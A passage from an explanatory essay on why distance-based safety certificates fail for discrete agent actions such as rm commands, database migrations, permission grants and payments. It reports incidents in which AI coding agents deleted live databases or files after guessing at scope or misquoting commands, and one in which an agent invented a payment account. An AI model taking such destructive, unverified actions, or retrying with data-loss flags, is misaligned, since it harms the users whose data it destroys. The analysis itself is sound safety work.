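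The proof covers machines too, but the radius for the stopping car still contained a continuous range of other speeds. When actions are discrete, there may be no other action between the approved one and the nearest unacceptable one.

The usual distance for text is the Levenshtein distance, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines as the number of characters one must replace, insert or delete to turn one string into another. This distance is always a whole number. If some unacceptable action is one edit away from a, then L > m and the radius is below 1. The only action less than one edit from a is a itself, so the certificate covers only the action that was already approved.

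Discreteness makes the guarantee empty only when one of the nearest neighbouring actions is unacceptable. If the nearest unacceptable action is five edits away, a certificate could cover up to four edits. If a booking system offers a slot every twenty minutes, the manager's 30-minute radius still covers the slots on either side of two o'clock.

### One space in a delete command

Suppose an executor has approval to empty a project's `build` folder, which holds files that a compiler can recreate. From the project's main folder, it would run:

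`rm -rf build/*`

Here `rm` deletes, `-r` includes folders and their contents, and `-f` suppresses requests for confirmation. The asterisk stands for every visible name, so the command deletes everything visible inside `build`. Adding one space gives:

`rm -rf build/ *`

This command has two targets, the `build` folder and everything visible in the main folder. It deletes the whole project except for hidden files.

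Let V be the share of the project's visible files outside `build` that survive. V is 1 for the approved command and 0 for the one with the extra space. The two commands are one edit apart, so L is at least 1. If the approver would tolerate losing one file in a hundred, τ is 0.99, the margin is 0.01, and the radius is at most 0.01 edits, which is too small to include any other command.

A more lenient approver wouldn't help much. With τ = 0.5 the radius is at most half an edit, and it reaches a full edit only at τ = 0, where the approver accepts the loss of every file. The bound also doesn't ensure that the score falls gradually, since it allows a single edit to lower the score by the full 1.

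Some other edits to the same command are harmless. A second space after `-rf` changes nothing, and removing the asterisk deletes the `build` folder along with its contents, which leaves V at 1. Removing the slash gives `rm -rf build*`, which would also delete a file called `build-notes.txt`. Because all these commands are one edit from the approved one, a certificate that depends only on distance must accept all of them or none. It can accept none because the stray space is harmful.

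Changing the units of distance or score doesn't help. If each edit counts as 100 units, L becomes 100 times smaller and the radius grows from 0.01 to 1, but the nearest other command is then 100 units away. If the score runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the margin and L both grow a hundredfold and the radius stays the same. A different way of measuring distance could help only if it put the dangerous command further away than the harmless ones, which requires some knowledge of what the commands do.

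An engineer might instead replace V with a smoother model of the approver's judgement. Suppose the model gives the approved command a score of 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.005. With τ = 0.99, the radius is now two edits. But the stray space is only one edit, so the model must score the command containing it at 0.995 or more, and the certificate covers a command that deletes the project.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrated this problem in image classifiers trained to ignore small changes. Its attacks changed an image's true category while staying within the permitted distance. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60 percent of the images altered by an automated method and 12 percent of those altered by hand.

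Methods that don't use a Lipschitz constant have the same limit. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies a classifier by randomly deleting parts of an input and estimating how often it gives each answer. It then checks every input within one edit, within two, and so on. A correct certificate still has to stop before the nearest input that changes the classifier's answer.

### How far certificates for text reach

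*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes Lipschitz constants for small networks that classify text character by character. It rounds the certified radius down to a whole number, so 0.99 becomes 0. It counts a sentence as verified if the network classifies it correctly and the certificate covers every edit up to a given distance.

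On SST-2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment labels, they tried two ways of lowering the constant. One added a penalty for large constants during training, and the other held the constant at 1. Their results for one way of measuring the size of the network's internal vectors were:

| Training | Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,850 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
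| Penalty 0.001 | 65 | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty 0.01 | 1.4 | 60.1% | 1.7% |
| Penalty 0.1 | about 0 | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| Constant held at 1 | 1.0 | 62.8% | 7.3% |

The network with the largest penalty has the highest verified accuracy, but always giving the same answer would score 55.7 percent. That network is robust because its output barely depends on the sentence. An executor could likewise make its score robust but useless by rating every command the same.

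Some sentences failed certification only because the bounds were loose. In another SST-2 experiment, networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 classified 69.95 percent of sentences correctly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested every one-character edit directly, which could mean more than 33,000 variants of a single sentence. The correct answer survived every edit for 48.78 percent of sentences, but the Lipschitz certificate covered only 14.57 percent. So about 21 percent of sentences were classified correctly but were one edit away from a wrong answer. Another 34 percent were safe at that distance, but the certificate didn't cover them.

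Results were much better on a sample of 50 items from a fake-news dataset, where the best certificates covered 91 percent at one edit and 75 percent at two. Longer texts seem easier to verify. The verified SST-2 sentences averaged 127 characters and the others 98, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character probably matters less in a longer text. The approved `rm` command has only 14 characters, and adding one can reverse its effect.

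### Machines that turn one sequence into another

An executor carries out a whole plan, so it also matters how much one changed action can alter the effects of later actions. Computer scientists have studied this kind of question with finite-state transducers, which are machines that read a string of symbols, move among a fixed number of internal states, and write output symbols as they go.

Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, define a transducer T that gives one output per input as K-robust if

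d_out(T(s), T(t)) ≤ K · d_in(s, t)

for all inputs s and t that T accepts and that are a finite distance apart. K plays the role of L, but it limits the change in a whole output string instead of a single score.

In one of their examples, no K works. Distance here is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two strings of equal length differ. The machine writes "aaaa" when given "aaaa" but "bbbb" when given "baaa", so changing one input letter changes four output letters. With inputs of length k + 1, the same change alters k + 1 output letters, so a long enough input breaks the bound for any K. If inputs can have at most 1,000 letters, K = 1,000 works, but it allows a single change to rewrite the entire output.

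A second machine writes "bbbb" for "aaaa" and "abbb" for "baaa", so changing the first input letter changes only one output letter. It is 1-robust for inputs of any length. Both machines have finitely many states and discrete symbols, but only the first machine carries the effect of the first letter through the rest of the input.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every transducer and every pair of distances in a broad class, whether the transducer is K-robust for a given K. This holds even for deterministic transducers, which never have a choice of next step. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The problem is to determine, given pairs of words such as (a, ab) and (ba, a), whether some sequence of the pairs spells the same string on both sides. In this example, the first pair followed by the second spells "aba"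 on both sides.

The proof constructs a transducer that reads a list of pair numbers tagged L or R and writes the left-hand or right-hand words of those pairs, followed by an end mark. Two lists are a finite distance apart only if they contain the same pair numbers in the same order. For lists with opposite tags, the input distance is the combined length of the two outputs minus 1. The output distance adds 2 for each position where the letters match and 1 for every other position.

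With the end mark, both outputs in the "aba" example have four letters. The output distance is 8 and the input distance is 7, so the machine isn't 1-robust. If even one letter had not matched, the output distance would have been at most 7. The machine is therefore 1-robust exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a general test for 1-robustness could be used to determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. Rescaling the output distance extends the result to any other K.

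The distances in this proof are contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular tool is hard to check. Henzinger and colleagues also give a polynomial-time procedure for synchronized transducers, whose output stays in step with their input apart from a buffer of limited size. Such transducers include Mealy machines, which write exactly one letter for each letter they read. The procedure runs two inputs and their outputs side by side, adds up K times the input distance minus the output distance, and searches for a total below zero. It works only if a suitable automaton can compute the distances. With more complicated distances, the question becomes undecidable even for a machine that just copies its input.

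Finding out whether any K exists can be easier than checking whether a given K works. For transducers that read finite strings and give one output per input, an algorithm can answer the first question under the same class of distances. It looks for a loop in which two runs read identical letters while the distance between their outputs keeps growing. The first example machine has such a loop, because after its first letter it can keep reading "a" while writing either "a" or "b". If no such loop exists, the algorithm can calculate a K that works, though that K may be very large.

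Later research hasn't removed the general obstacle. *Edit Distance of Finite State Transducers* (2024) reports that a local version of the Lipschitz condition, which applies only to inputs within a fixed distance of each other, is decidable for certain kinds of transducer. Dartois, Héam and colleagues (2026), in *Hamming distance between finite transducers*, describe the full condition as undecidable in general. They study the easier question of whether two transducers given the same input ever produce outputs that differ in more than k places. This question is decidable, and efficiently so when k is fixed. It corresponds to comparing an approved procedure with a modified one on the same inputs.

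*Lipschitz Robustness of Timed I/O Systems* (Henzinger, Otop and Samanta, 2015) extended the idea to systems that respond to the timing of their inputs. For example, two monitors could check whether ticks arrive within ten seconds of each other. The offline monitor waits for the next tick and then labels the whole interval "on time" or "late". If ticks arrive every 10.1 seconds instead of every 10, its entire output changes from "on time" to "late". The online monitor reports "on time" after each tick and switches to "late" once ten seconds have passed, so the same delay changes its output for only 0.1 seconds per interval.

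For the classes of timed system in which K-robustness was shown to be decidable, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The proof for circuits uses a circuit that permanently turns on a signal if its input traces a route through a graph to a chosen target. Changing one bit at the last step keeps the signal off, so the outputs for the original and changed inputs differ for as long as the input continues. The circuit is K-robust exactly when no route to the target exists, so checking its robustness requires finding out whether it can ever reach a particular state.

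### What this implies for plans

A plan is also a sequence. If its actions are the input symbols and their effects are the output, the software that the agent acts on is the transducer. Suppose a plan starts with `cd /srv/test`, which selects a folder, followed by twenty commands that use relative paths. Changing `test` to `live` makes all twenty commands run on the wrong folder. If every command used a full path instead, changing one path would affect only that command, unless a later command used its result.

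Limiting the number of changed effects doesn't make them acceptable, because the Hamming distance counts mistakenly deleting a temporary file and mistakenly deleting a customer database as one change each. A plan-level guarantee still needs an approval score, and its certified radius is limited in the same way as for a single action. If a plan has nine robust steps and the `rm` command, and losing the project makes the whole plan unacceptable, its radius is less than one edit. Longer texts gave larger certificates because each character mattered less, but a disastrous step is just as harmful in a longer plan.

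The polynomial-time procedure could suit a small tool, such as an approval form with a dozen possible states. It scales badly to a whole computer because its running time grows with the number of states. A folder in which each of 100 files may be present or absent has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, even ignoring the files' contents.

Some researchers simply assume a Lipschitz constant for the whole sequence. *Agent-Omit* (2026), which shortens the context that an agent carries from step to step, assumes that task reward is Lipschitz in the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. For sequences of limited length, some constant exists as long as no two sequences with different rewards share an embedding, so the assumption is weak unless the constant's size is given. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* makes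 a similar assumption about its scorer and cautions that its guarantee holds in expectation, not for each individual output. An executor carries out individual outputs, and a guarantee about the average does not rule out a destructive one such as the `rm` command with the stray space.

Certifying each step separately isn't enough either. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) treats actions as points in a continuous space and repairs a forbidden action by moving it to the nearest permitted point. The usual Lipschitz bound limits the loss at that step, but the paper notes that the bound doesn't limit the loss over a whole sequence, because a repaired action may change later states.

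The manager's plan to book a room and then send invitations shows how this can happen. The executor finds the room taken at 14:00 and books it for 14:20, well within the 30-minute radius. It then sends the invitations exactly as she approved them, at distance zero from the approved action, so everyone is invited for 14:00, 20 minutes before the booking starts.

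## How one argument changes what a command does to files, databases and permissions

The manager can correct a wrong start time by sending a second message. Deleted tables and leaked files are harder to put right, and sometimes changing one argument is enough to make a routine command cause such a loss. A stray space in an `rm` command is one example.

### The same address in a different field

Prisma is a toolkit for managing databases. Its command `prisma migrate diff` compares two descriptions of a database's structure and lists the steps that turn one into the other. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported in July 2026 that a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 had used this command while repairing a personal project. The command deleted all 22 tables in the project's live database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

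The agent had put the live database's address in the field for a "shadow" database, which Prisma uses as scratch space. The command needs one when it works from a project's `migrations` folder, and the user can supply its address like this:

`--shadow-database-url "<address>"`

Prisma wipes the database at this address because of how it makes the comparison. Prisma's *About the shadow database* and Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explain the process:

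1. The `migrations` folder holds a history of changes, such as "create a table of customers" and "add a column for phone numbers". It doesn't describe the structure that those changes produce.
2. To find out that structure, Prisma has to make the changes on a real database, in order.
3. The history begins with an empty database, so Prisma first clears the shadow database. It does this at the start of every run, without asking.
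4. Prisma then replays the history, reads the resulting structure and compares it with the target.

Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards, so it holds no data to lose. But many hosting companies don't let Prisma create databases, so their customers have to supply an address for it. Madden notes that Supabase, which hosted the wiped database, is one of these companies.

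The live address was a valid value and would have been correct in Prisma's ordinary `url` field, which sets the database to work on. In the shadow field, the same value causes Prisma to erase that database. Prisma's documentation warns users never to put the same address in both fields, so a check that treated similar values as safer would wrongly favor the destructive setting.

Checking the command's name would not help much either. Prisma had already added a guard that stops AI coding tools from running `prisma migrate reset`, which is meant to wipe a database, without the user's explicit consent. A guard that checks only for that name would miss a `migrate diff` with the wrong address. Prisma 8, the version that Madden describes, no longer uses a shadow database.

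People make the same mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a customer of the hosting company Railway, reports running `prisma migrate diff` with the address of a live business's database in the shadow field. The database had 66 applied migrations before the command and no tables after it. Railway said in an automated reply that it couldn't restore the data, and azarapersi had no backups.

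The safe and destructive versions of this command differ by one argument. V, the share of live tables that survive, is 1 for the safe version and 0 for the destructive one. If distance is the number of changed arguments, the certified radius of the safe version is therefore less than 1, however strict the approver is.

### What a name refers to when the command runs

The same command can have different effects depending on the state of the disk, because a path such as `mirror/data` specifies only where to look. On Windows, the path may lead to a junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but points to a folder somewhere else.

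Junctions were involved in a large loss of files in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock options. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh required a fresh test copy, which the developer called a mirror.

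TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the project's own script couldn't refresh the old mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear it out. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions that pointed back to the live project. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 (87 percent) were live files.

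The script had a safeguard, but reports differ on why it failed. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, says the script avoided symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but that a junction is not a symbolic link. TechRadar says the safeguard protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. The script also deleted most of the data that Git, a program for tracking versions of files, needed to restore the project. Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but it couldn't supply the files' contents.

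If the 614 junctions had been ordinary folders holding copies, the same script would have deleted only the test copy. The approval score therefore depends on both the action a and the state s of the computer when the action runs, so we can write it as V(a, s). Let s be the state with ordinary folders and s′ the state with junctions. The text of the script is identical in both, so a distance that compares only text is zero. The Lipschitz bound then becomes

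|V(a, s) − V(a, s′)| ≤ L · 0 = 0.

This is false for every L, because the score is much lower in s′. The `rm` command with the stray space had a valid Lipschitz constant, though it was too large to be useful. Here, no constant works unless the distance also counts differences between states.

Counting the folders that differ wouldn't be enough, since a single junction to the top of the live project could expose everything in it to deletion. Someone with an ordinary account could also change what a deletion reaches after it has been approved, without editing the command. Standard users can generally create junctions to any folder on the system, while symbolic links require administrator rights or developer mode (Microsoft, 2025).

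Settings files can cause the same problem. Many programs read their database's address from a file called `.env`, so a command that uses this file may not mention the address. Madden describes a case in which an agent was asked to change one field in a database's structure and deleted 87 tables, because `.env` pointed to the production (live) database.

Neither problem is specific to AI. *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked when loadin preferences*, a bug report for the graphics program Blender, describes how version 3.2.1 deleted the contents of a linked folder when an add-on was installed as a junction. But agents make it harder for an approver to rely on experience, because an agent may write a new script for each job, as Claude Code did here.

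### An assumption about scope

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a staging environment for testing, separate from the production environment that its customers used. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with one call to Railway, which hosted them.

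The agent had been working in staging when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's later statement that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". A language model's explanation of its own earlier action isn't strong evidence of what caused it, but the call itself shows why such a guess would be risky:

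`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

Nothing in this line identifies the environment. The volume's identifier is an arbitrary string that looks much the same whether the volume holds test data or a company's bookings, so an executor could not determine what two volumes contain by comparing their identifiers character by character.

The call also included a token, another long string, which proved to Railway that the caller had permission. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane says he had created the token only to add and remove web domains. He didn't know it could also delete volumes. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account.

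Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation or environment. Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single environment, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. If the same deletion call had carried a token that worked only in staging, Railway would presumably have returned an error instead of deleting the database, though only one opaque string in the call would have changed.

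A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told them that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data and, as Tom's Hardware reports, extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

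The accounts of these three agent incidents come largely from the developers who lost the data. The AI Incident Database lists a Reddit post and two articles as its reports on the Prisma case, and the Reddit post about the junctions is no longer online. The PocketOS case is better supported because Railway confirmed the call. All three help to show that one wrong argument or one unnoticed fact about a system can cause a very large drop in V, which gives a lower bound on L. They can't show how often small changes are harmless, because few people report commands that work.

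### Selectors, quotation marks and flags

Many commands use a selector, a pattern or condition that picks out the targets, instead of naming each one. For example, suppose a booking system has 10,000 bookings, numbered from 1. To delete booking 4, it could run this command in SQL, the standard language for databases:

`DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = 4`

Changing `=` to `<` would delete three bookings, and changing it to `>` would delete 9,996. Leaving out the `WHERE` clause would delete all 10,000, a mistake Madden calls "the classic agent-generated data wipe".

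The number of deleted bookings also depends on the contents of the table. In a test table with only four bookings, the version with `>` would delete nothing, so an executor that tried it there first would see no harm and could then delete nearly every booking in the live table.

When a command lists its targets, one extra item can do damage. Willison (2025) records a case in which a final `~/` in an `rm` command added the user's home directory to the list. A wrong quantity can do similar damage. In the 2017 Amazon S3 outage, a mistyped input took more servers offline than an engineer had intended.

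Quotation marks tell a program where a name begins and ends. They are easy to get wrong when one program passes a command to another, because each program may interpret them differently. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a user reports that an agent tried to remove a folder called `US` with this command:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q "US""`

`rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The command contained the right folder name, `US`, so a reviewer could easily have read it as correct. According to the log, it instead deleted files from the root of drive D:, stopping only at files that Windows protected. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, another user reports a similar loss, and Cursor's reply points to bad quoting in an `rmdir` command.

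Flags change how a command works without changing its target. A flag such as `--force` typically skips a check, so a command that would have stopped with a warning goes ahead. The risk is greater for an agent because error messages sometimes include instructions to use these flags. Madden quotes one with an instruction to add `--accept-data-loss` to ignore warnings about data loss. An agent that retries with adjusted parameters, as the Model Context Protocol allows, may follow that instruction. The retry would differ from the failed command by one flag, and it could delete data that the check had protected.

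Leaving out a value can also select the more dangerous mode. Abdelwahab describes an internal Railway function that normally schedules a volume for later deletion. If its `delayDeletion` flag is false, or if a required field such as the user is missing, the function deletes the volume immediately. A gap in the record of who asked for the deletion can therefore remove the period in which someone could undo it.

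#### Settings that force a replacement

An edit can destroy something even when it contains no instruction to delete. Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, works from a file that lists the servers, databases and other resources an organisation wants. When an engineer edits the file, Terraform changes the real resources to match. It can make some changes in place, but for others it must destroy the old resource and create a new one.

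Terraform connects to each service through a plug-in called a provider, whose programmers mark the attributes that can't be changed without replacing the object. According to HashiCorp's *ForceNew*, any change to a marked attribute triggers a "destroy-create cycle". Terraform destroys the old object before it creates the new one by default, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Terraform destroys resources before updating dependent resources*.

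Another thread, *How to force resource replacement when Computed/Optional attribute removed from config?*, gives an example in which someone removes one line, which named an encryption key, from the configuration of an invented resource. Terraform labels the change "forces replacement" and plans to add one resource, change none and destroy one.

How much this matters depends on the resource. Replacing a server that stores nothing may cause only a short interruption, but a replacement database would be empty unless something restored its contents, even though it would have the new settings. *Terrfaform execution plan* explains that the kind of change an edit causes depends on the provider. The edited line doesn't show which kind it will be, so two neighbouring lines in the same file can have very different effects.

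Terraform announces the replacement before making it, whereas Prisma wiped the shadow database without a prompt. The announcement gives an executor a chance to stop, but the effect is just as abrupt. The person in the invented example ran Terraform with `-auto-approve`, which skips confirmation, so Terraform printed its plan and immediately destroyed the resource.

### Permissions that spread

Granting access changes what other people and programs can do later, without deleting or altering any data. If V measured only the immediate effect on files, it would have the same value whether an agent shared a payroll file with one colleague or with everyone.

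The recipient of a permission is called a principal. It may be a person, a group or a program, and some systems also accept a wildcard that stands for every principal. Consider these two actions:

`grant(principal="dana", right="read", object="payroll")`

`grant(principal="*", right="read", object="payroll")`

Changing one argument in a permissions command can extend read access to a file from Dana to everyone, including people who join the company next year. An approver can't check the broader grant by going through a list of current users, because the list may grow.

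A wildcard can also determine what a permission covers. For MySQL, a widely used database system, Prisma's documentation recommends granting certain rights, including the right to delete tables, on databases whose names match `prisma_migrate_shadow_db%`, where `%` stands for any ending. Replacing the pattern with `*.*` would extend the grant to every database on the server. But if a particular server setting is on, MySQL treats `%` as an ordinary character, and the same recommended grant doesn't cover the shadow databases that Prisma creates.

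#### A chain of grants

A permission can spread further if its recipient can pass it on. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* describes a small system with two rights, `own` and `read`. An owner can transfer ownership of a file to someone else. An owner who also has `read` can grant `read` to others.

At the start, Alice owns a file but nobody has `read`, not even Alice. Since a person must already have `read` to grant it, no sequence of commands will ever let anyone read the file. Now suppose an administrator gives Alice `read`:

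1. Alice grants `read` to Bob.
2. Alice transfers ownership to Bob, who now has both rights.
3. Bob grants `read` to Carol, whom Alice may never have met.

Bob could do the same for anyone else. By adding just one right, the administrator made it possible for a stranger to read the file. An approver who considered only whether Alice should read the file would miss this.

#### Whether a right can leak

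This small system is easy to analyse by hand, but larger ones may have thousands of users and many rules for passing on rights. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could always determine where a right might end up.

An access matrix is a table of permissions. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. A command may first check that certain rights are present. It then performs one or more basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object.

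A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it immediately before. Leaks can be intentional, since owners often want to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the subjects that the owner trusts and asking whether the remaining subjects could leak the right.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. An access matrix can imitate any such machine:

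- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a tape cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces these rights. If the machine needs more tape, the command also creates a subject.

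The right that represents a Turing machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can tell, for every set of commands and access matrix, whether a right will leak. This holds even for some fixed sets of commands, because a suitable set can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

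The question is decidable when every command performs only one basic operation. A command that creates a subject then can't also give it any rights, so new subjects do little to help a right spread. This limits the length of the command sequences an algorithm has to search. Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof wrongly ignored commands that remove rights. Removing a right and then adding it back counts as a leak under the original definition. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds.

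Few real systems are that simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. If commands can't create subjects or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, like the robustness question for timed systems. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, list the general problem as still undecidable when no one can take rights away.

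Safety is much easier to decide under some other restrictions. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues also stress that their theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. Some cloud services can now compare access policies automatically.

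An executor that knows the state of the disk can work out which files a delete command would remove. Permission grants are harder because, by the theorem, even an executor that knows every current permission has no general method for determining who might eventually get access. If the approver's score depends on that, the executor may be unable to calculate V even for the grant that the approver has already accepted.

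## How one detail changes a payment, a message or a commitment

The effect of a payment, a message or a promise also depends on how other people respond. When an agent sends an email, the software's part is finished when the message reaches an inbox. The email's effect then depends on who reads it and whether they treat it as binding.

Institutions also draw sharp lines. A bank has made a transfer or it hasn't, a seller has accepted an offer or hasn't, and a secret stops being secret when an outsider reads it. People rely on these lines to make plans. For example, a family can't safely move out of its old house until it has bought the new one. But a small change to an action can move it across one of these lines and abruptly change its effect.

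### Payments and orders

A payment might look like this:

`pay(payee="4471-0823", amount=1250.00, currency="EUR")`

Raising the amount by one euro costs the payer one euro, so V can fall gradually as the amount grows. Account numbers have no such gradual scale, because the next number may belong to a stranger. Changing `EUR` to `JPY` cuts the payment's value by more than 99 percent, even though the numerical amount stays the same.

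Some banking systems include check digits in account numbers so that getting any single digit wrong produces an invalid number. Any two valid account numbers therefore differ in at least two digits, but this doesn't help if an agent picks the wrong valid account.

A human trader made a well-known error of this sort. On 8 December 2005, Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share in J-Com, a recruitment company making its debut on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, for 610,000 yen. Instead, it offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen each, CBS News reports. That was 41 times as many shares as J-Com had issued, but the exchange processed the order.

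J-Com's stock had opened with bids and no sell orders, according to Nikkei's *Flubbed Sell Order Sends J-Com Shares On Roller-Coaster Ride* (2005). The Japan Times (2005) reports that the shares first fetched 672,000 yen and then plummeted, and that 421.3 billion yen worth changed hands during the day.

Mizuho tried three times to cancel the order. Wright, in *Japan: TSE sued over Mizuho keystroke blunder*, blames the failure on a fault in the exchange's software. The exchange also told reporters that it doesn't undo completed trades, even when the order was a mistake. So buyers could keep filling the order, and Mizuho couldn't reverse the sales. *Mizuho losses prompt rethink* puts the possible cost to the firm at more than $340 million.

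Both versions of the order have a total value of 610,000 yen. If d were the difference in total value, the distance between the two orders would be zero, and no Lipschitz constant could account for the difference in their effects. A cap on the value of each order wouldn't have stopped the mistake. Comparing the order's price with J-Com's recent public offering price of 610,000 yen a share would have exposed it immediately.

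Other firms had made the same swap. Yomiuri (2005) reports that in 2001 UBS Warburg offered 610,000 shares in Dentsu, an advertising company, at 16 yen each when it meant to offer 16 shares at 610,000 yen each. A month later, Deutsche Securities mixed up price and quantity in an order for Isuzu shares. That order did no damage because it arrived just before the market closed and the exchange never processed it.

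AI agents have made payment errors too, though few public reports describe them. In 2025, Anthropic reported on *Project Vend*, in which its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A customer who doesn't know the shop's real account can't tell such a request from a correct one.

A more dramatic case, from February 2026, has weaker support. ForkLog quotes a post from the account of Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot built by an OpenAI employee, saying it had tried to send someone four dollars but sent its entire holdings, about a quarter of a million dollars. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the bot sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. These accounts conflict, since a thousandth of $250,000 is $250, not four dollars.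 Sikder's report is also third-hand, and a bot's joking post is poor evidence of what went wrong. The case illustrates how an agent could lose all its holdings by entering one wrong amount, but it doesn't establish that this happened to Lobstar Wilde.

Banks and payment companies have begun to tie an approval to a particular payee and amount, which avoids the need to judge closeness.

### Messages

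Compare these two replies to a supplier:

- "We are now able to accept your offer."
- "We are not able to accept your offer."

"We are now accepting your offer" and "We are not accepting your offer" differ by one letter, but the first may create a contract and the second turns one down. Leaving out "not" can also reverse an instruction, as when "Do not ship the order" becomes "Ship the order".

Readers can sometimes repair such errors. A 1631 edition of the King James Bible left the "not" out of the commandment against adultery, but readers presumably weren't misled, because they already knew the commandment. But a warehouse that receives "Ship the order" has no reason to suspect a missing word.

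A wrong recipient is harder to notice, because the text of the message may be perfect. In March 2025, Jeffrey Goldberg, editor of The Atlantic, revealed that the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added him to a Signal group chat where senior officials then discussed coming air strikes in Yemen. The Guardian later reported that Waltz's phone had stored Goldberg's number under the name of a government spokesman. If so, Waltz chose the right name, but it led to the wrong person, much as a junction can lead a delete command to the wrong folder.

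A score for how well a message keeps a secret has to be the minimum over its recipients, because secrecy depends on the least suitable reader. One extra name can therefore take the score from acceptable to disastrous. An average over the recipients would have hardly changed when Goldberg joined that chat, since nearly everyone in it was supposed to be there.

A message can go to the right people and still disclose too much. In September 2021, the UK's Ministry of Defence emailed a group of Afghans eligible for evacuation after the Taliban took power. The sender put their addresses in the "To" field instead of "Bcc", which hides recipients from one another. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, which later fined the ministry £350,000, this exposed the details of 245 people. Two of them then replied to the whole list, and one revealed their own location.

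The email addresses would have been the same in either field, just as a database address is the same in Prisma's ordinary and shadow fields, though Prisma treats the two very differently. The replies disclosed more information, and the ministry could not control them. "Reply" and "reply to all" are neighbouring buttons in most email programs, and the harm from choosing the wrong one depends on who is on a recipient list that the sender may not have checked.

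### Commitments

In contract law, the traditional common-law rule, often called the mirror-image rule, is that an acceptance has to match the offer. A reply that changes the terms is a counter-offer, which rejects the original offer.

In the English case *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), Wrench offered to sell his farm for £1,000. Hyde offered £950, which Wrench refused, and Hyde then said he would pay the full £1,000. The court held that there was no contract, because Hyde's lower offer had ended Wrench's offer. An executor that bids 5 percent below the approved price to save its employer money could lose the deal in the same way, even if it offers the full price a minute later.

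US sales law is more forgiving. Under section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a definite acceptance can form a contract even if it adds or changes terms. Between merchants, an added term normally becomes part of the contract unless the offer ruled out new terms, the other side objects in time, or the term "materially" alters the deal. According to the code's official commentary, for example, adding reasonable interest on overdue bills is usually a minor change, while removing the standard warranties is a material one.

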